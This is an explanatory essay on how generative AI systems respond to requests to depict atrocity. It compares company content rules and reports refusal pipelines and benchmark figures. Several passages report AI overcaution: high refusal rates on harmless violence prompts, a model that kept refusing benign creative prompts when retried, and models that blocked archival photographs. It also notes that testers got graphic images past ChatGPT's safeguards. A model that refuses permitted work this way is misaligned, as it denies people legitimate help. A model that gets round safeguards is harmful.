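# How Generative Models Should Depict Atrocity, Death and Suffering When Asked

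## What people ask for and the three ways a model can respond

Generative models are programs trained on large amounts of existing material to produce similar text, images, sound or video from a written request, or prompt. Some users ask for scenes of atrocity, death and suffering, such as massacres, executions, famine, torture or a parent's grief. Teachers want them for lessons, novelists for chapters and campaigners for posters, while some users only want to shock. In 2023 Amnesty International marked the second anniversary of police violence against protesters in Colombia with four generated pictures, and later regretted it. *Photorealism versus photography* (Hausken, 2024) examines the case at length. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026), an audit of how AI applications represent Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, describes social media flooded with generated history, from fake photographs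 of concentration camp victims to videos of famous events.

People argued over pictures of atrocity long before anyone could generate them. *Generic visuality of war?* (Makhortykh and Bareikytė, 2025) traces the depiction of war from photographs of the Crimean War in the nineteenth century to film, television and phone video. Those pictures required someone with a camera near the event, whereas a generated picture requires only a sentence of text. The tools are also good. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the image generators available in October 2026, including one from Google that accepts up to fourteen reference pictures, keeps five characters consistent from scene to scene and uses web search for accurate detail. Companies write rules for how their systems should respond to requests to depict atrocity, and the possible responses fall into three broad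 kinds.

### Refusal, literal depiction and indirect rendering

A refusal gives the user no depiction. The model may decline in words, or a separate filter may block the prompt before the model runs or the finished image before the user sees it. Makhortykh, Zucker and colleagues (2023) noted in *Shall androids dream of genocides?*, a paper on generative AI and the memory of mass killing, that Bing Image Creator banned prompts about atrocities and that Midjourney, another image generator, kept an explicit list of forbidden prompts.

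Literal depiction shows or describes the harm itself in explicit detail, such as the wound, the body, or the moment the shot lands. This is usually called graphic content, a term that covers words and sound as well as pictures. Indirect rendering conveys the harm without showing it in full. For example, writers and artists can depict the moment before, the aftermath, an object left behind, or the face of a witness, or use a drawn style instead of a photographic one.

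The three responses are regions on a scale. If a user asks for a picture of soldiers shooting villagers against a wall, a system could produce nothing, or it could withhold the picture and offer a paragraph about the killings. It could show the wall the next morning with shoes in front of it, a woman watching from a window, or a charcoal drawing of distant figures falling. It could show the same figures close up and in colour or, at the far end, produce a photorealistic image with the wounds in focus. Nobody could say exactly where in that series indirect rendering stops and literal depiction starts. Realism and gore also vary separately, since a charcoal drawing can dwell on a wound and a photorealistic image can show an empty shoe.

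In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) graded text models' answers in a similar way. They sent the same 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and sorted the responses into full compliance, partial compliance and non-compliance. They judged each response by the content it delivered, since a model may say it refuses and then supply the content anyway. The models complied fully 17% of the time and partially 4%. The researchers had picked prompts that a safety classifier marked as unsafe, so the figures don't show how often a novelist gets what she asks for. Li and colleagues also point out that a model can reinterpret a request as a harmless one without saying so. A user who asks for a massacre and gets a misty field may not recognise that as a refusal.

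OpenAI trains its models to consider a response between full compliance and refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) calls this safe completion. The model answers with an acceptable version of a request instead of declining it. The training examples teach the model to choose between a direct answer, a safe completion and a refusal that directs the user to a better alternative. A later stage of training scores each answer's safety from 0 to 1, so a slight breach reduces the model's reward and a severe one removes it. More than half of the prompts in the paper's tests concerned illicit wrongdoing, where the acceptable version leaves out the working details. It is harder to decide what an acceptable version of a massacre should leave out, because the details are often the reason for asking.

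### Four facts that change the answer

The same request can call for a different response depending on whether the event happened, whether anyone could identify the people in it, what form the output takes, who is asking, and who will see the result.

A depiction of a real event can contradict the record, while an invented event has no record to contradict, though someone can still pass it off as real. Image models do not distinguish real events from invented ones unless their makers add safeguards. In March 2024 Makhortykh and Bareikytė asked Midjourney and the Russian generator Kandinsky for "a professional photo" showing each of 41 Ukrainian cities and towns under attack, occupied or liberated by either Russia or NATO. NATO has attacked no Ukrainian city, and Russia never occupied Lviv, but Midjourney produced an image for every prompt. Kandinsky, developed by a majority state-owned Russian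 bank, blocked 49% of the prompts and produced no images when a prompt included the word "Ukraine". Both models have changed since then, but the audit shows that one had few safeguards and produced whatever was requested, while the other's safeguards had more to do with censorship than with accuracy. Many requests also mix the real and the invented, such as a fictional family in an actual famine.

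Newsrooms already face the problem of identifiable victims. In *Should news outlets show graphic images of mass shooting victims?*, The Journalist's Resource put that question to twelve experts after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022. Most thought journalists should try their best to get consent from the victim or the surviving family. One of them, Jennifer Midberry, said families should be told in advance that the pictures will end up as hurtful memes. Barbie Zelizer of the University of Pennsylvania said that the harder it is to identify the people in a news picture, the more graphic the picture tends to be. A generated crowd of strangers has no relatives to ask for consent, but the problem returns when a prompt names a real victim or a caption ties the invented faces to a real group of the dead. Amnesty had real photographs of the Colombian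 protests but used generated ones to avoid showing the protesters' faces. Its critics objected that fictional people had replaced the actual protesters.

The form of the output matters because people read words, drawings and photographs differently. Makhortykh and colleagues had ChatGPT write a short account of what happened at Sobibor, the Nazi death camp in occupied Poland, and had the tool Rytr make an image of a memorial with victims in the style of an oil painting. Few viewers would mistake an oil painting for a historical record, but a photorealistic version would gain some of the credibility of a photograph. Archaeologists have worried about this for years. Hausken cites the information scientist Isto Huvila, who warned that photorealistic reconstructions of prehistoric finds can suggest that archaeologists know more than they do. Zelizer argues, in what she calls a minority view,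 that a news event worth reporting in words is also worth showing in images.

A model often has to judge who is asking from the wording of the prompt alone. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts that sought the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic compound. It answered the neutral one in full and refused the one that sounded suspicious. A user who writes "I am a history teacher" may or may not be one. The eventual audience is harder to predict, even for the user. In March 2023 Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative group Bellingcat, generated pictures of Donald Trump under arrest to see how press coverage of such an arrest might look. Trump had not been arrested, and within days the posts had nearly five million views.

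### What a camera records and what a model produces

A digital camera records light from a scene and turns it into an image file. Hausken separates two functions that photographs combine. Depiction is showing something in a picture, and detection is recording information that anyone can look for later. On this account, photorealism is a style that painters developed in the late 1960s to imitate the look of photographs. Generated images have adopted the style, but they depict scenes without recording them.

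Sobibor shows the value of detection. Many people believed that the Germans had erased every trace of the camp straight after a prisoner uprising in October 1943. Then, as the Sobibor Foundation reported in *Unknown photos from 1944 show the grounds* (2025), one of its members rediscovered 17 photographs in a Soviet report dated August 1944. One shows a gate still standing at the entrance to the path that led to the gas chambers. The archaeologist Ivar Schute recognised the place at once because he had dug up the foundations of that gate and its guardhouse. The photographer did not need to know that the gate would later settle whether the Germans had erased the whole camp straight after the uprising.

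In the most common design for an image model, a developer adds random noise to an enormous number of captioned pictures and trains the model to remove it. To make a new image, the model starts from noise alone and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt, until it reaches an image that is likely given the prompt and the training pictures. An essay in the photography magazine Aperture compares this to averaging billions of images together. No light from the event enters the process at any stage. If asked for a gate at Sobibor, the model will produce a plausible one, but a historian who studied its hinges would learn something about the gates in the training pictures and nothing about the camp, however good the image looked.

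Photographs mislead too. Wu and colleagues mention staging, darkroom editing and false captions, all much older than AI. A single image can also combine photographed and generated material. Starling Lab, a joint project of Stanford and the University of Southern California, describes an experiment with a 1940s photograph of the forced detention of Japanese Americans in *The Post-Photographic Age Is Here. What Does That Mean for Trust?* (2026). The lab used a model to turn the photograph into a three-dimensional scene that a viewer could move through. The model filled in buildings and landscape that the camera had never captured, and nothing on the screen marked which parts it had added.

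Labels help only up to a point. Many generators attach provenance data, which is metadata or an invisible watermark recording how an image was made. Wu and colleagues stress that a valid credential documents the file but cannot confirm that the event happened, and that a screenshot can remove the metadata. Web search also complicates matters because it lets a model put a real street sign into an image of an incident that never took place.

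Depictions of atrocity can fail in two opposite ways. Sanitising makes a real atrocity seem milder, vaguer or more evenly shared than the evidence shows. Fabrication presents an invented victim, scene or event as real. In November 2026, for example, a generated picture showed a film crew staging the suffering of children in flooded Gaza. Driver debunked it in *AI image attempts to cast doubt on Gaza flooding hardship*.

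### Three requests

In request A, a history teacher asks for a photorealistic picture of prisoners at Sobibor. The event and its victims were real, and a class will see the result in the form most easily mistaken for documentary evidence. *Documents and Photographs Provide New Insight into Operations*, from the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, says that at least 167,000 Jews were murdered at the camp, and that there was almost no photographic evidence of it until the museum acquired the collection of the camp's deputy commandant, Johann Niemann. The museum counts about 50 loose photographs of the camp in that collection, while EHRI's archive catalogue entry, *Sobibor perpetrator collection*, counts 62. They mostly show SS staff, who are named, along with several unidentified prisoners. A model has very little to work from, especially because most material on atrocities sits in archives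 that are often only partly digitised, as Makhortykh and colleagues note. The faces, clothes and huts it produced would very probably come from pictures of other places.

In request B, a novelist asks for an account of a village massacre told by a survivor. The output is text, and novel readers expect invention. The village may be fictional, but if the novelist names a real one, or gives a killer the name of a living man, the historical record and the people in it matter again. The choice of narrator also matters, since a survivor who hid in a loft might describe the sounds through the floorboards, the yard the next morning, or every wound, and each falls at a different point on the scale.

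In request C, a user asks for a picture of an air strike reported yesterday. The user may only want to understand the news. A recent attack shows the conditions in which such a picture would circulate. On 8 October 2026 missiles hit the international airport in Riyadh and destroyed a Saudia airliner. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, said they had fired them. Real photographs showed smoke and wreckage, but none of those in circulation the next day showed the missile striking. Within hours of the attack, a fake video of the moment of impact was on X. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Missile Striking Saudia Airliner At Airport In Riyadh* (2026) exposed it by comparing the terminal's roofline with real photographs and by slowing the footage, which showed a service vehicle turning into something like a cardboard cutout. Five AI-detection tools had found no strong signal that the video was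 AI-generated. Full Fact concluded that someone had made the clip with AI in *AI video of plane at Riyadh airport exploding circulates online* (2026), published a week after the strike.

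## What the companies' written rules say

A company that offers a model to the public has to decide in advance how the model should respond to requests like these three. Most large developers publish at least some of their rules, and a leak in 2025 exposed some of Meta's. The rules differ on how much violence a model may show by default and which purposes justify more. They also differ on whether it matters that an event really happened, that a child is involved, or that the output is a picture.

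### OpenAI's rule on gore

OpenAI (2025) publishes its rules in the Model Spec. Under the version dated October 27, 2025, its models should not generate erotica or "extreme gore" except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where such content is appropriate. The rule applies to text, images and sound, including "violent visceral noises".

All three requests could qualify for an exception, because the teacher's prisoners are a historical subject, the massacre is part of a novel and yesterday's air strike is news. An exception only permits gore, so the model still has to judge whether a wound belongs in the answer.

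OpenAI does not define "extreme", and its wording varies. The heading above the rule omits the word and prohibits "erotica or gore". The introduction to that part of the Spec allows gore only in "specific circumstances", such as educational, medical or historical contexts. It is therefore unclear how the model should handle a request for a moderately bloody scene with no stated purpose. Both examples under the rule are about sex, so they don't help. In one, a user asks for an explicit story set on a train, and the model declines to be explicit but writes a milder version. By analogy, someone who asks for a battlefield scene with no further context might get one that leaves out the wounds.

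OpenAI added the exceptions after the ban. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* reported that the first Model Spec, from May 2024, ruled out anything unsuitable for "a conversation in a professional setting", which OpenAI said might include extreme gore. That test works badly for atrocity, since surgeons, historians and war crimes lawyers all discuss wounds at work. By February 2025 OpenAI had replaced it with a list of acceptable contexts. The version Slashdot quoted had "creative" where the October text has "artistic", and a novelist would qualify under either word. Many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode", and in the October text OpenAI says it is still exploring how to let them generate gore in age-appropriate contexts.

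### What developers can change

OpenAI gives every rule in the Spec a level of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. From highest to lowest, the levels are root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody, including OpenAI, can override a root rule in a conversation. OpenAI can adjust a system rule through its own messages to the model, but users and developers (customers who build their own applications on OpenAI's models) cannot.

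The gore rule is a system rule, so developers cannot switch it off by telling the model to ignore it. But a studio can tell the model that it is writing dialogue for a horror game, and that context may be enough to meet the artistic exception. OpenAI can loosen or tighten the rule for a particular product or age group without rewriting the Spec.

Accuracy ranks lower. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as user-level defaults, which a user can override with an explicit instruction. Novelists need this so that the model can describe massacres that never happened. But it also gives users more control over whether an atrocity is true than over how bloody it is. Rules restricting manipulation might stop someone who openly asks for a hoax. The gore rule would not, because it depends on how explicit a scene is and what it is for, and a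 hoax may contain no gore, like the fake video of the missile hitting the airliner in Riyadh.

Root rules also restrict some depictions. OpenAI forbids its models to create content that praises, endorses or aids violent extremist agendas, but allows factual and critical discussion in news, history and education. A model may describe an Islamic State execution for a history lesson but not for a recruitment pamphlet, even if the pamphlet isn't graphic. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a sample of propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites". The acceptable answer quotes an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s, labels it as propaganda and explains why it is dehumanising. The unacceptable answer gives the quotation and a date without criticism.

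### Why material the user supplies is different

OpenAI tells its models to comply with limited requests to transform text the user supplies, even when they could not normally produce the result. It lists translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying, formatting and correcting grammar. This is a root rule, so it outranks the rule on gore. A model should therefore translate a survivor's testimony into English for a historian, even if the testimony is full of explicit injuries.

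OpenAI reasons that translating text a user already has adds little to their ability to cause harm, and that many other tools could translate it. It also wants to support legitimate work such as content moderation, which requires sorting and labeling disturbing material.

The permission covers only what the user has put into the conversation, so a title or web address is not enough. The model must not add new disallowed content or guess at missing parts. If the testimony breaks off halfway through a killing, the model can translate up to the break but cannot use this rule to invent the rest. It might still write the scene as fiction under the artistic exception, but it would then be generating the gore rather than translating it.

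The listed tasks all involve text. Pictures are harder because changing a photograph usually means adding to it. A model that colours a black-and-white photograph of a mass grave has to choose colours for the blood and skin that the user didn't supply.

### The 2026 version and the gap between rules and behaviour

OpenAI released its newest Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it has reorganised the guidance around five underlying values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, support for human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

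Two of the additions to OpenAI's rules that Mowshowitz describes bear on violent requests. One is several pages of instructions on using context and a user's history, which could help a model recognise a teacher who has spent a month preparing lessons on the Holocaust. The other tells the model not to get around a prohibition by delegating the task, for instance to another program. Mowshowitz's main complaint is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

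The Spec is a target, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully meet it. It usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of what the models do. Training can lag behind a change in the text, or teach the model something OpenAI did not intend. The Spec also covers only the model, not the rest of the product, such as its filters.

### Stricter rules for teenagers

In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the model should take extra care with subjects including self-harm, dangerous activities and "graphic or explicit content". The company commits to putting teenagers' safety first, even when that conflicts with other goals, and to treating them neither condescendingly nor as adults.

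The limits on roleplay are more specific. CDO Magazine reports that models should avoid first-person violent roleplay with teenagers, even when it is not graphic or is presented as fictional, historical or educational. For adults, a historical or artistic purpose makes extreme gore permissible. If a sixteen-year-old asks the model to play a soldier at a massacre so that she can question him, it should refuse or offer another exercise, even if her history teacher set the task. She could still ask what the soldiers did. The rule is less clear about a short story narrated by the soldier, which is written in the first person but is not a roleplay.

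These rules work only if OpenAI knows who is under 18. Some users give their age, and ChatGPT estimates it for others. When the estimate points to a minor, OpenAI automatically reduces exposure to "graphic violence or gory content" and to violent role play. If the company is unsure, it defaults to the teenage version. Adults who get the stricter rules by mistake can restore full access by sending a selfie to an identity-verification service. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says people on the teenage version can still use it to learn and create.

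Developers who build their own applications can use a version of these protections. In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of teen safety policies in the form of prompts for a model that checks content against a written rule. One covers graphic violent content. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) reports that the company offered the policies as a starting point and that they do not reflect the full extent of its internal policies.

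### Meta's two sets of rules

In August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. Meta confirmed that it was authentic. Most of the public anger concerned a passage that allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, which Meta removed after Reuters asked about it.

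The passages on violence in Meta's standards used sample prompts to show the limits. For the prompt "man disemboweling a woman", the standards allowed a picture of a man threatening a woman with a chainsaw, but not one of him attacking her with it. For a request to show someone hurting an old man, they allowed punches and kicks, but not death or gore. For a request to show children fighting, they allowed a picture of a boy punching a girl in the face, but not a realistic image of one small girl impaling another.

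Meta judged images by what they showed. In the examples that Reuters published, the user's reason for wanting the image didn't matter, nor did whether the event was real. This makes Meta's rule easier to apply than OpenAI's, because a reviewer can see whether a picture contains a wound, but it also makes the rule cruder. A contractor following the chainsaw example would give the same picture to a criminologist and to a man fantasising about his former wife. The substitute is a form of indirect rendering, since it shows the moment before the injury, but it is still a picture of a woman in terror.

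The document included a warning that its examples were not necessarily ideal or even preferable outputs. The examples marked the limit of what Meta would tolerate, so they are poor evidence of what its model usually produced. Meta declined to give Reuters the revised document.

Meta has a separate public policy on what people may post to Facebook and Instagram. It removes sadistic remarks about suffering and the most graphic material, such as videos of dismemberment, visible innards or charred bodies. It allows some graphic posts that raise awareness of human rights abuses, armed conflict or terrorism. It puts some disturbing material behind a warning screen that viewers have to click through, and restricts it to adults. Meta considers a post's purpose and whether what it shows is real, because the post may document a real event.

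### Google, Anthropic, xAI and Midjourney

Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app rule out sensational, shocking or gratuitous violence, whether real or fictional, and give excessive blood, gore or injuries as an example. Google adds that it considers context, including educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses. "Gratuitous" is a different test from OpenAI's "extreme". A forensic description of bodies in a mass grave may be extreme without being gratuitous, and even a little blood can be gratuitous where it serves no purpose, as on a birthday card. Google's test suits atrocity better because it depends on the purpose of the detail, but it also leaves more to the model's judgement.

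Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the most open about relying on judgement. The constitution it published in January 2026 lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties, but the list does not include gore. For most other requests, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh costs and benefits. It recognises that fiction can explore torture, abuse and crime from complex perspectives, and that some people will use fiction as a shield for harmful requests. A business that builds a fiction-writing product on Claude can ask it to depict violence, but Claude may still hold back if the user appears to be a minor or wants material that promotes violence. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the 2026 Model Spec widened the difference.

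Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 prohibits customers from using Claude to promote, trivialise or depict graphic violence or gratuitous gore. Read strictly, that would rule out much serious war fiction, which depicts graphic violence without trivialising it. Anthropic's constitution allows businesses to adjust Claude's defaults only within the usage policy, so whether a novelist can get an explicit massacre scene depends on how Claude reconciles the two documents.

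The acceptable use policy that xAI, the maker of Grok, issued in January 2025 had no rule on gore. Users could do as they liked provided that they obeyed the law, did no serious harm to people and respected the product's safeguards. In 2025, Midjourney's community guidelines prohibited gore and made no exception for history or news. Their examples of gore included blood, severed limbs and pictures of someone being shot or bombed.

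Midjourney's written rules were among the strictest, yet it generated images for Makhortykh and Bareikytė of NATO attacks on Ukrainian cities, which never happened. A ban on gore does little to prevent false images of a war, because a burning street without bodies is not gore.

| Company | Default | Exceptions | Real events | Minors | Text and images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 Spec) | No extreme gore | Science, history, news, art and similar; text the user supplies | History and news can justify gore | Less graphic content and no first-person violent roleplay for teenage users | Same rule, which also covers sound |
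| Meta (leaked 2025 standards) | Violence short of death or gore | None in the published examples | No distinction in the published examples | Limits on violence between children in pictures | Published examples of violence are pictures |
| Google (Gemini) | No gratuitous violence | Education, documentary, art, science | Same test as fiction | No age limit in the violence rule | Same rule |
| Anthropic | No graphic violence or gratuitous gore in the usage policy | Claude weighs the purpose; businesses can ask for violence in fiction | Part of the judgement | Extra caution if the user seems to be a minor | No separate rule for pictures |
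| xAI (2025 policy) | No rule on gore | Not needed | No distinction | No age limit on violence | No distinction |
| Midjourney (2025 guidelines) | No gore | None | No distinction | No age limit in the gore rule | Image rule |

### Hosting a picture and producing one

Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that Meta's leaked standards raised a different problem from the familiar arguments over social media, because a company whose model generates troubling material is producing it rather than hosting a user's post. She thought the moral, ethical and technical difference was clear, but that the law had not yet settled its consequences.

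News pictures strongly support her distinction. If a witness films an air strike and posts the video, the footage exists whatever Facebook does. Removing it may protect some viewers but may also hide evidence of a crime, so a warning screen is a reasonable compromise. If a user asks a model for a picture of the same strike, refusing hides no evidence, and producing the picture adds an invented scene to the real ones in circulation. A warning screen wouldn't help much, since it marks a picture as disturbing, not as false.

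Written news is different. A model that summarises published reports of the strike is also producing something, but readers can check the summary against the reports, and they know less if the model refuses. Historical text is similar. A model's account of the killings at Sobibor may contain mistakes, as a textbook may, but producing it is a normal part of teaching. In these cases the distinction supports greater responsibility for accuracy, but it gives no reason to avoid the subject or leave out the gas chambers.

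Hosting and producing are also hard to separate in practice. A model that translates a survivor's testimony produces new sentences, but the content belongs to the survivor, and OpenAI's rule on supplied text reflects much the same idea. A model that searches the web and displays a museum's photograph of Sobibor is closer to hosting. The photograph would often serve the history teacher better than a generated picture, because her class would see something a camera recorded.

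A company might reply that the user is the real author, since the model only carries out a request. That argument is strongest when the model supplies exactly what the user described, and weaker when the company's rules change the picture. The user in Meta's example asked for a disembowelment and did not mention a chainsaw. Whoever wrote the standards chose the chainsaw and the threatened woman, so the company shaped that picture more than it would have shaped a literal one. The same is true whenever a model replaces a wound with a drawing, an empty shoe or a witness's face. Indirect depiction may be the better response, but it makes the company responsible for choosing what the viewer sees.

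## Refusal: how it works and what it costs

Refusal still requires deciding which requests to refuse, even though it can seem to carry the least responsibility because the company doesn't have to choose what the viewer sees. In an image system, several programs screen each request in turn, each using different information, and they sometimes block requests that the company's own rules allow.

### From the prompt to the picture

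OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (8 September 2026) describes one such sequence. The card explains how OpenAI tested two image models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, and what safeguards it added. The history teacher who wants a photorealistic picture of prisoners at Sobibor would have to get past three checks before she saw it.

First, a language model compares a user's prompt with OpenAI's policy. If it finds a violation, the user gets a refusal and the image model never runs. No image exists yet, so this check can only assess the request. It might block even a request for an image without blood, because OpenAI's policies also forbid convincing fakes of sensitive real events.

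If the prompt passes, a second program, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks it again along with any pictures the user has uploaded. OpenAI trained this model to reason about the user's intent as well as the policy. It also analyses prompts and uploads together, because a harmless photograph and a harmless-looking instruction can combine into an abusive edit. *Auschwitz Museum criticises Musk's AI for adding dreadlocks to Holocaust victim* (Notes from Poland, 2025) reports that in June 2025 xAI's Grok added dreadlocks to a portrait of Rufim Hermannstadt, a Polish Jew killed in Auschwitz. A filter that checked the portrait and the hairstyle separately would block neither.

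The image model may make a milder picture than the one the user asked for. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, describes an optional thinking mode that reasons before it draws. OpenAI trained this mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones, an approach it calls safe completion. In a test with prompts written to break the rules, 22.0% of pictures from the ordinary mode violated policy, compared with 6.7% from thinking mode.

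Finally, the safety reasoning model inspects the finished picture, which no other check sees, and can block it before it reaches the user. In the test of Images 2.0, the system generated 3,112 pictures in its ordinary mode, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them violated policy. The check on the picture caught 598 of these, and the check on the prompt caught 529, including 60 that the picture check had missed. Together they caught 658, and the remaining 27 would have reached the user.

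OpenAI's staff write the policy, but software applies it to each request.

### How a text model refuses

A text model can refuse without this machinery. During training, its developer rewards it for declining certain requests, so the network that writes its answers also writes its refusals. It can therefore give a reason, answer part of the question or suggest something else. Li and colleagues found that models differ a good deal in how much they do this. Of the 144 refusals they collected in which GPT-4o gave no reason, 72% were identical. Newer models vary their wording more and tend to explain their refusals.

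*UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes model-level refusals from system-level ones, in which the surrounding software returns an error or nothing. A novelist whose massacre scene gets a model-level refusal can ask what the problem was and explain the chapter. She can't do that with an error message, and she may not know whether the problem was a word, an uploaded reference picture or a generated image she never saw.

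When OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, ChatGPT's chat model could decline to pass a prompt to the image tool, and separate filters checked the prompts it did pass on. None of the open-source models tested in *UniSAFE* showed any sign of a working filter.

### The violence and gore figures

OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts it designed to produce forbidden pictures, and sorted the results into three outcomes. The figures for its "Violence / Gore" category were as follows.

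| Outcome | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 (baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe image | 83.1% | 85.9% | 81.6% |
| Blocked | 16.3% | 12.2% | 16.5% |
| Unsafe image shown | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |

The most common result was a picture that OpenAI's grader rated "safe." The card does not include the pictures, so readers cannot tell whether "safe" meant a battlefield without wounds or something unrelated to the request.

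Sunburst let through a third as many unsafe images as Flare or the baseline, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI doesn't say how many violence prompts it used. The percentages are consistent with 467 prompts, which would mean three unsafe images from Sunburst and nine from each of the others. Flare had a higher share of safe images and a lower share of blocks than the baseline. Both differences were statistically significant, though OpenAI did not correct for running many tests.

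OpenAI wrote these prompts to break its rules, so the figures do not show how often people ask for such things, as the company notes. They also do not measure how the systems handle legitimate requests. A system that blocked every picture of a war cemetery could still score zero for unsafe images. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 do not report how many acceptable requests the systems refused.

A model with a low failure rate on a fixed set of prompts can still fail on others. In June 2026, testers obtained graphic images from ChatGPT, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*.

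### Measuring over-refusal

To measure over-refusal, researchers collect requests that sound dangerous but are acceptable, send them to a model and count the refusals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on training safer text models, uses 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest, two established sets. Another model labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal count against the model being tested.

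A model's test results depend on how the prompts are worded. *SSP-Bench* (2026) generates harmless questions near the boundary, drawing partly on Wikipedia articles about sensitive topics. Its instructions specify short, casual questions without phrases such as "for my thesis", on the grounds that real users assume good faith and rarely justify themselves. A pupil who wants to know how many people a gas van held will probably just type the question. A model that becomes more permissive only when users state a respectable purpose will serve her badly, even though it does well on formal test prompts.

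OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives over-refusal figures for violent images. "Not_unsafe" measures how well the system avoids output that breaks the rules, and "not_overrefuse" measures how well it avoids refusing requests that comply with them. OpenAI had outside testers look for weaknesses and turned their conversations into an automated test, then added a second set of synthetic conversations. The results below are for violent, abusive or hateful imagery.

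| Test set | Safeguards | Avoided unsafe output | Avoided over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers (1,266 examples) | Filters only | 91.4% | 91.7% |
| Human testers | Filters and chat model refusals | 95.2% | 79.5% |
| Synthetic (1,627 examples) | Filters only | 95.9% | 88.9% |
| Synthetic | Filters and chat model refusals | 96.8% | 82.1% |

On the human testers' prompts, letting the chat model refuse as well cut unsafe results from 8.6% to 4.8% but raised over-refusal from 8.3% to 20.5%. On the synthetic prompts, it cut unsafe results by less than one percentage point and raised over-refusal by almost seven. These refusals happened under fairly permissive rules. OpenAI's policy at the time generally allowed violence in artistic, creative or fictional contexts and was looser than its policy for DALL·E, its earlier series of image models.

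Over-refusal looked much rarer on prompts that OpenAI modelled on real use, at 0.7% across all categories with every safeguard switched on. Most people never ask for anything near the boundary, but a teacher preparing a lesson on a death camp does every time, so her results are probably closer to the testers' than to the average user's.

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests image models from several companies on 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories, including violence. The researchers had a language model write prompts in exaggerated language and kept those that another model tended to refuse. Refusal rates for the harmless violence prompts ranged from 1.5% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to 86.5% for FLUX1.1-Pro. Google's Imagen 3 refused 32.5%, and DALL-E 3 refused 15% through OpenAI's developer interface and 34% through the ChatGPT website. Cheng and colleagues suspect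 that the website applied stricter settings to the same filters because it served the general public.

Ordinary users would be refused less often than these rates suggest, because the researchers chose prompts to provoke refusals and ran FLUX at its strictest setting. All five systems are now old, but the pattern across them is still informative. The systems that responded most safely to harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. FLUX relied on a filter that inspected finished pictures, so checking the image can be as imprecise as checking the prompt.

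One reason image models refuse acceptable requests is that people often build safety tests around what a picture contains. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark for image models, classes any clearly visible blood as risky "regardless of context", including in medical and stylised pictures. A developer who tuned a filter to that standard would block a diagram of battlefield surgery along with a torture scene. *Keep It CALM* (2026) argues that researchers should also judge a safeguard by how well it preserves acceptable material, and lists educational, medical, artistic and historical prompts among the uses to protect.

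Models also refuse some uploaded pictures. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) asked models to predict how viewers would feel about photographs from standard psychology collections. GPT-4.1 blocked only sexual images, while Gemini 2.5 Flash also blocked images of corpses, accident victims, severe wounds, a bloodied child and predators eating their prey. An archivist who wanted captions for photographs of a massacre could expect similar refusals, even though the photographs already exist and she is asking only for text.

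Newer systems still refuse harmless requests, some much more often than others. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test for stereotypes, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for GPT Image 2. Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 44.0% of the prompts about race, including a neutral one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. These prompts did not concern violence, but most requests about a genocide also have to name a people. In *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused four harmless creative prompts as cyber threats, and kept refusing them when the researchers retried.

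Where a user lives, or what she writes about, can also affect how often a model refuses. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that DALL-E 3 refused 52% of prompts about politics in Ukraine and 50% of those about politics in Russia, but fewer than 17% of those set in English-speaking countries. Imagen 3 answered every prompt.

### Words on a list

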